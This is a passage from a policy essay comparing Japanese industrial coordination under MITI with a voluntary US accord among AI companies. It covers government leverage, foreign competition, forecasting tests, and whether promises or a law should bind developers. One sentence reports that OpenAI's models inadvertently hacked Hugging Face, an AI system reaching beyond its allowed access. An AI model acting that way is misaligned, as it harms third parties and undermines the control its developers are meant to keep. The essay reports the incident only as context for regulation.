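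The first premise is the weaker one. Few of its conditions were necessary in every case. Solar firms cooperated for decades without a foreign industry to copy, and carmakers who were bitter rivals kept to their export limits because the government could refuse them licences. One strong condition could make up for a missing one, so the absence of several conditions does not mean that coordination on AI must fail. The pessimist also has to show that the US government has nothing that makes up for them, as export licensing did in Japan.

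### Restraint, fear and foreign competitors

MITI's visions promoted industries, while AI safety means asking companies to hold back, so Japan's cases of restraint are the closer match. They do not make the outlook better, because those promises held best where outsiders could punish a breach. Promotion is also the easy part of the relationship between government and industry in the United States, as the meeting of 24 companies suggests.

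A more hopeful objection is that fear of accidents can provide a common target, as catching up once did. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that such breaches had renewed calls to curb the technology. An accident at one company brings demands for rules on all of them, so each has some reason to care about the others' safety, which raises b in the compliance condition. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

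The letter asked hospitals, water companies and others to strengthen their defences, which several of the signatories sell. The signatories did not promise in it to build less capable models. Fear also fades, as the urgency of the 1973 oil shock did, and people who share a fear can still disagree about the remedy. In the encryption case, the NSA reportedly saw the danger as a reason to do less research, while the companies saw it as a reason to do more.

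Some of the government's newer leverage may matter more than contracts. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. This is one journalist's account, it doesn't name the models, and it is hard to reconcile with the agency's later insistence that it is not slowing AI. If he is right, p × L is much larger than it appears from the text of the June order or the Accord, and some restraint that looks voluntary is not.

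Data centres also need electricity and permission to connect to the grid. Smith reports that they use about 4 to 6 per cent of American electricity and could use up to 12 per cent by 2028. Officials who can speed up or delay a connection control something companies need repeatedly, as Japanese companies once needed foreign currency. But most of these officials work for states and local utilities, and they are usually concerned with the price of power.

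Export rules are less useful against American companies because they mostly restrict what foreign competitors can buy, but they help a pact indirectly. Amodei wants to keep the controls while the United States negotiates with China on safety, since he thinks a full pause is not feasible if authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Foreign competition is also the most serious difficulty for any American agreement to go slowly. Japanese companies in declining industries could limit output together only while few imports reached Japan, as MITI's advisers recognised in 1993. If foreign developers were six months behind and American companies agreed to wait 75 days after each new model, twice a year, the lead would shrink by five months in the first year if the waiting delayed all their work. In practice it would shrink less, because American companies would do other work while they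 waited and any foreign developer that relies on copying their models would slow down too. But a pact that gave up a large part of the lead would soon lose political support in Washington. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was among those that made the Seoul promises of 2024, and the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither comes close to binding a foreign company to a common pace.

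### What to expect of the Accord

Each of the three explanations for the fate of the visions leads to a different forecast.

| Account | What should happen to the Accord | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Companies comply while the White House can hurt one that does not, and slacken when it loses a court case or interest | Compliance stays the same after the government loses its hold on a company |
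| Mostly for show | Every signatory sets up the four layers of control, and nobody holds back a model because of them | A signatory delays a profitable model on an auditor's advice while companies outside the Accord release theirs |
| Common goal reached | Joint work continues topic by topic until one side considers the problem solved | Companies abandon a topic that they and officials both still consider unsolved |

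Telling the three accounts apart requires events for which they imply different outcomes. Companies would appoint an auditor on all three accounts, so counting how many do will not be enough. The courts have yet to settle how far the government can go in punishing a supplier like Anthropic. If the government loses, companies that follow its wishes out of fear should become more independent, while companies that were only going through the motions, or that share its aims, should carry on as before.

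Encryption offers a second test. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing over their own systems by mid-2027. If the third account is right, they should then become less willing to share cryptographic findings with the NSA, even if the agency's power over them has not changed. If they keep sharing, they probably have some other reason.

Comparing the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon would help test the sceptics' forecast. Neither company has signed the Accord, but both deal with many of the same customers and the same federal offices as the signatories. If their testing and release decisions match the signatories', the signatures have probably made little difference. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because two companies are a small comparison group and both have close business ties to signatories.

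Anthropic's delay of its next model already counts somewhat against the sceptics, because a company that had just sold $81 billion of shares gave up time it could have used. The delay is consistent with each of the other accounts. Anthropic may have wanted better security because a stolen model would hurt it too, or it may have wanted better relations with officials who had asked for caution. If the NSA does make private requests, outsiders cannot tell which motive led to the delay. Historians of MITI had the same trouble explaining why companies complied in the 1950s.

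### A promise or a law

The encryption episode is the strongest support for voluntary coordination. Two rival companies found something dangerous in their own laboratories, told the government and limited who could see it. No law had defined the danger, because nobody had known that AI models would find it. VandeHei, who is usually sceptical of AI governance, called the result "smart, proactive thinking". Companies may also report more than they have to if they trust officials to respond sensibly, whereas expecting a fine gives them reason to consult their lawyers before reporting.

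Promises are also easier to revise than statutes. Altman wants limits on superintelligence that rise as confidence in the safeguards grows, which is difficult to write into a statute without giving someone wide discretion. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the Accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

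The argument for a law is that it binds companies that would rather not comply. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, and the waiting example supports him as long as the penalty is large enough and reasonably certain. A law also covers companies founded after the others made their promises, and it stays in force after a particular president loses interest. Such a law is so far hypothetical. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks from Amodei's first essay with no new laws and no real enforcement, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

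David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would be writing rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. A $20 million audit would cost 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. The usual answer is to apply the rules only to the most powerful models, as the European Union does with the heaviest duties in its AI Act. That would exempt most of the small models that businesses adapt for themselves, which are the ones Sacks has in mind. Safety advocates reply that small models with few safeguards can be dangerous too, so exempting them gives up some protection. I think exempting smaller models is the better compromise for now, because the incidents that prompted the Accord came from the largest developers.

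Suspicion of the companies' motives is a separate matter. In September the political commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leader does benefit if everyone has to stop. Karpf still wanted regulation, but by someone other than Amodei. A law drafted in Congress, with Anthropic as one witness among many, would partly meet that objection.

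Law and voluntary promises can also work together, as they did with pollution in Japan, where the law set only the minimum. For frontier AI, that minimum might be modest. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents, let in an outside auditor and publish the auditor's findings, and leave the details of testing to agreements that change with the technology. It could also require officials to put in writing any request to slow or stop a model, even if the record stays classified for some years. Japanese companies won the right to ask for written guidance only in 1993, after officials had given most of the guidance that mattered.
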